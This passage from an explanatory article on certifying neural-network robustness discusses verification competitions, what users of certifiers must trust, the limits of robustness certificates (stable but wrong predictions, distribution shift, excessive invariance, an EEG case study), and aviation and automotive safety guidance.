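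In the example above, both tools would therefore earn points. The organisers acknowledge that the rule cannot settle such cases, because their reference software also rounds. Another version of that software could give a different verdict on an input very close to a decision boundary. Using one fixed version makes the verdict reproducible, which is enough for scoring but does not show what another machine would compute.

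The competition also accepts a reported proof unless someone refutes it, as with ACT's transformer results. The tool SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and searches, and reports that a property holds if this range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the organisers counted 204 of them as correct. To catch false proofs, the competition includes problems with planted counterexamples that common attacks tend to miss. A longer-term goal is to require proofs that others can check.

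### What a user has to trust

A certificate holds for a deployed network only if the theorem is right, the code implements it correctly, the certifier's arithmetic does not invalidate the result, and the analysed network matches the one that runs. The table compares four certifiers on these points.

| Certifier | Theorem | Code | Certifier's arithmetic | Network it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
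| Original GloRo code | Proved on paper | Unverified, with known faults | Floating point | Exact real arithmetic |
| Tobler and colleagues | Machine-checked | Machine-checked | Exact fractions | Exact real arithmetic |
| Murray | Machine-checked | Unverified, tested against the verified certifier | Fractions, and 64-bit numbers with an error bound | Standard floating point in a stated format |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | Proved on paper | Unverified, tested in competitions | Floating point | Exact real arithmetic |

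Both machine-checked proofs also assume that the proof checker is correct and that standard facts about matrices, which the researchers stated as axioms, are true. A user of the Dafny program must also trust the compiler. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq but wrote the certifier separately in Python, with the help of generative AI. The exact-arithmetic part of this Python certifier reproduces the verified certifier's results on all three image classifiers, but the code for the rounding bounds has no verified counterpart to compare with.

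After certification, it is easy to deploy a network that no longer matches the certified one. Converting the weights to 16 bits, for example, produces a different network that needs its own certificate. The match may fail even with the same weights in the same format. Murray found that the software library TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 results with zero, which the machine-checked theory does not allow for. Murray worked out larger error bounds for this case on paper, but ran the experiments in other software that follows the standard rules.

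## What a valid certificate leaves unproved

Even if a certifier has no faults and the network it analysed is exactly the one that runs, a system that relies on the certificate can make dangerous mistakes. The certificate does not prove that the prediction is right or that real disturbances will stay within the certified radius.

### Stable but wrong

Suppose the correct answer for the worked network is "yes" whenever |x| is above 0.6. At x = 0.8 the score is −0.2, so the network answers "no", with a certified radius of 0.2. The certificate is valid, but it proves that the network gives the same wrong answer for every input between 0.6 and 1.

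Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong at an input remains so throughout the certified ball. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the model makes its prediction, and they see no current method that comes close to doing this.

Certified accuracy partly answers this objection because it counts only correct predictions. But it requires labelled images, and nobody labels the inputs that a deployed system receives. A designer can measure how often certified predictions are right on a test set, although the certificates do not prove that rate. Suppose a network certifies 700 of 1,000 test images and is right on 665 of them, but on only 180 of the other 300. Its certified predictions are right 95% of the time and the others 60%, so the system could act on the first group and refer the second to a person.

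A verifier can prove that a network is correct across a whole region of inputs if a rule specifies the right answer there. One of the ten safety properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks applies when another aircraft is far away and much slower. It requires one of the network's scores to stay below a fixed limit for every such input, and a verifier can prove this without test examples. Nobody has a comparable rule for which pixel arrangements show a pedestrian.

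### Inputs outside the test set

A new photograph almost never falls inside the ball certified around a test image. Suppose a camera photographs the same scene twice, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the two photographs are about 5.5 apart in Euclidean distance, so a certified ball of radius 1 around the first does not contain the second.

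Test scores can still predict how often a network will be both correct and certifiable on new inputs. If its certified accuracy is 60% on 10,000 images, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way, provided that future images come from the same source. A new camera or a different hospital breaks that condition, and the proof does not detect the change.

Rare errors are hard to rule out even when the source of the inputs stays the same. A network that makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test inputs could still have an error rate as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a network processing 30 images per second would make an error about every two minutes.

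The best response is to certify each new input as it arrives. This is quick with norm-1 layers but may take minutes with randomized smoothing or branch and bound. But a certificate doesn't show that the network was built for that input. Even if the designer had trained the network in the worked example only on inputs between −2 and 2, it would give x = 1,000 a score of 999 and a certified radius of 999. A system therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

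### Rotations, lighting and sensor faults

Many harmless changes are large in the usual norms. Brightening that 224-by-224 image by a tenth of the full range moves it a Euclidean distance of 38.8. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving the camera by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. A single dead pixel is a small change in the Euclidean norm, but it can exceed an ∞-norm limit of 8/255 many times over.

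Certificates can cover changes such as rotation and lighting by measuring them in their own units, such as degrees of rotation. Lighting is the easiest case. A change of contrast a and brightness b turns each pixel value x_i into a·x_i + b. A designer can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer whose only inputs are a and b. The layer is linear in both, so the usual verifiers can handle it, and they search over two inputs instead of 150,528.

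A certificate for changes of lighting can prove much more than one for a norm ball. Consider a classifier of two-pixel images that answers "yes" when x₁ − x₂ is positive. At (0.6, 0.4), lowering the first pixel and raising the second by 0.1 brings the score to zero, so the ∞-norm radius is only 0.1. Changing the brightness adds the same amount to both pixels and leaves the score unchanged, while changing the contrast multiplies the score by a positive number. The answer therefore stays "yes" under every such change of lighting, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white.

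Rotation is harder because each new pixel value blends several old ones in proportions that depend nonlinearly on the angle. A verifier can divide the range of angles into small intervals and, in each one, enclose every pixel value between two straight lines. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues found tight lines by fitting them to sampled angles, then shifted the lines by a bound on how far the pixel value could stray outside them between samples.

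Randomized smoothing can also add noise to an image's brightness or angle instead of its pixels. With random brightness shifts of standard deviation 0.2 and a winning probability of 0.977, the formula certifies every shift up to 0.4. Because only one quantity is noisy, the certified range does not shrink as images get larger. The proof works because two brightness shifts in a row equal a single shift. This is only approximately true of rotations, since each one blurs the image a little, so the certifier must also bound the blurring error. Linyi Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that this approach achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

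These certificates cover only the changes that someone has expressed as a formula. A proof for rotations does not extend to fog or a scratched lens. Combining changes also takes a lot of computation, because dividing each of five quantities into 100 slices gives ten billion cases to check.

### Certified where the true class has changed

A network can also be too stable. *Excessive invariance* means that its prediction stays the same when the true class has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with an image classifier that can run backwards. Its output contains the class scores and many other numbers that play no part in the prediction. The demonstration has three steps:

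1. Run the network on one image and keep its class scores.
2. Run it on a second image and keep the unused numbers.
3. Join the two and run the network backwards to obtain a new image.

Jacobsen and colleagues constructed an image that looks like one picture, but a network gives it exactly the same probabilities as a different picture for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used a gradient search to produce nearly the same effect on an ordinary 152-layer network. They partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which does not reward a network for using every clue to the class once a few are enough.

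Those changes were not limited to a small ball, so they did not conflict with any certificate. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, later found the same failure inside the ball and reported that training for robustness in a norm makes classifiers more vulnerable to such changes than ordinary training does.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a certified network against human judgement. The network classified handwritten digits and had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ∞-norm radius of 0.4. For each of 100 test images, a program looked for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 images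 by hand within the same radius, so that they seemed to show another digit.

Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered images. They all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit, which happened for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones.

The certified network kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof behind the 87% was correct. It guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same, even on images that people labeled differently after the change.

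A valid certificate can cover changes that alter what an image shows. Suppose every pixel of a digit image is either 0 or 1, and the network first rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 doesn't affect the rounded image, so every prediction has a valid certificate at that radius. But a person can see a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, and the stroke may turn a 3 into an 8 without changing the network's prediction.

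The underlying problem is that distance in a norm does not match how similar images look to people. For most images, the nearest image of another class is closer than some images of the same class. For these images, any certified radius small enough to exclude changes that should alter the label also excludes some that should leave it unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance without this defect would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, a program could classify any image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

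A smaller radius can avoid this conflict, and most certificates for photographs already use one. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ∞-norm changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people, while the networks in the 2026 verification competition were tested at 2/255. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph took a Euclidean change of 19, compared with certified radii of up to about 3. The conflict is established for handwritten digits, but it would matter more for photographs if certified radii grew, particularly where the object is small.

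A smaller radius did not remove the effect entirely, since digit networks trained at radii below 0.1 still agreed with people less often on the altered images than an ordinary network did. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained this way for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

### A bound that certified no decision

In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested EEGNet, a small network that uses electrical signals from the scalp to predict which of four movements a person is imagining. Its mean accuracy over nine people was 59.4%, against 25% for random guessing. A PGD attack with a radius of 0.25 lowered the network's mean accuracy to 33.7%, even though the study's "Lipschitz-style certificate" remained valid for all nine people.

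The check behind that certificate was

change in output ≤ L · radius,

where L is the product bound. Every network satisfies this inequality at every radius, because that is what a Lipschitz bound means. To certify a decision, one must also compare L · radius with the margin, and the check never did.

In the worked network, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, moving the input from 0 to 1.5 raises the score from −1 to 0.5. This change of 1.5 is within the Lipschitz bound, but it changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The margin certificate guarantees the same answer only for inputs less than 1 away from the original input.

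Bindra also ran the proper test, which requires a margin above √2 · L · radius. No decision passed at any radius above zero. Failure at the smallest of these, 0.05, means L was at least 14 times the margin of every correct prediction. The attacks therefore contradicted no certificate, and Bindra calls the result "a gap, not a contradiction". In the study's summary, Bindra also describes the gap as independent of architecture because two classical decoders lost 33.5 and 24.4 points under attack. But the study did not compute a Lipschitz certificate for those decoders, so their losses show only that the attack works on them too.

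A tighter bound might certify some of EEGNet's decisions, but certified accuracy cannot exceed the network's accuracy under attack, which is 53.7% at a radius of 0.05 and 33.7% at 0.25.

The study is still right to warn that a buyer who sees the word "certificate" may assume it refers to the decision. A safety report should therefore state the exact property proved and the share of inputs that passed.

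Bindra also simulated sensor faults, which a norm describes poorly. Dropping channels at a severity of 0.10 lowered accuracy by 15.6 points, and strong random noise lowered it by 30.9. Shifting the signal by 32 time steps lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, although it changes almost every number in the recording. The tests used signals that software had already cleaned, so faults in a real device could have different effects.

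### What safety regulators ask for

Approval for a safety-critical use depends on the whole system. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within its *operational domain*, the declared range of conditions for its use. The amount of evidence should match the risk and how far people rely on the system.

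The paper asks how developers verify the "generalisation and robustness properties" of a model but does not prescribe a method of proof or a minimum radius. In its more detailed 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants to verify that the trained model is stable under small input fluctuations across the operational domain, and to verify separately that it is robust in adverse conditions.

None of this is a settled rule yet. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. As of September 2026, public comments had closed and EASA had not yet responded to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its technical guidance, which extends it to systems that may operate with no person present. How applicants should meet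 the requirements is partly a research question, and EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that several areas need more work to find workable methods.

The table sets the main requirements in EASA's conference paper against what a sensitivity bound can supply.

| Requirement | What a sensitivity bound supplies | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to input disturbances | Proof for stated inputs, norm and radius | Measurements showing that real disturbances fit the norm and radius |
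| Adequate performance in the operational domain | No evidence of correctness | Labelled test data from that domain |
| Representative data | Nothing | Checks on how developers selected and labelled the data |
| Abnormal and edge cases | Proof only for cases inside a certified region | Scenario tests, simulation and fault tests |
| Detection of drift and unexpected behaviour | A radius for each input, if the certifier is fast enough | Monitoring after deployment |
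| A workable human role | At most a signal to hand over | Training, alerts and a means of override |
| A link to the safety assessment | A number that the assessment can use | Analysis of what each wrong output would cause |

A sensitivity bound alone does not fully meet any of these requirements. Even for robustness, someone has to show that the certified radius is relevant. If a sensor's error can reach 0.3 and the certificate only covers errors up to 0.1, the proof does not apply to most of the possible errors.

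The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It distinguishes stability (whether the output stays the same over a stated domain) from sensitivity (how much the output varies there). It also covers relevance (how individual inputs influence the output) and reachability (which states a network can bring about over several steps). The standard describes how to assess these properties but leaves the people responsible for the system to decide what result is acceptable.

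Guidance from the SAFESCAD project on shared control of cars, published by the University of York, shows how such proofs apply to a real task. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu discuss a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. This prediction is needed to determine whether the driver can take over safely.

Some of the network's mistakes are worse than others, so besides ordinary robustness the guidance defines *targeted robustness*, which means that one particular wrong answer does not occur within a given distance of the input. Suppose the scores are 3 for "fast", 2.6 for "medium" and 0 for "slow", and the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. The margin formula certifies an unchanged prediction only up to a distance of 0.28, but the certificate against "slow" extends to 2.12.

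Grese and Pasareanu also recommend finding the smallest increase and the smallest decrease in each input that alter the prediction. For the worked network at x = 0.4, these are an increase of 0.6 and a decrease of 1.4. When a network has several inputs, these results do not guarantee that the prediction stays the same if more than one input changes at once. For example, the score 1 − x₁ − x₂ at (0, 0) stays positive for any increase below 1 in either input alone, but reaches zero when both rise by 0.5.

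The guidance suggests grouping the data into clusters that each have one label, so that verification covers more than the surroundings of single examples. A verifier then finds a radius around each cluster's centre within which the prediction stays constant. While driving, the car could check whether a new input lies in one of these "safe regions" and pass control to a simpler safety system if it doesn't.

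The verifier proves that the network gives the same answer throughout the region, but not that the answer is right. The only evidence for that is the examples in the cluster. A driver whose readings fall in a "fast" region may still react slowly, and only data from drivers can show how often that happens.
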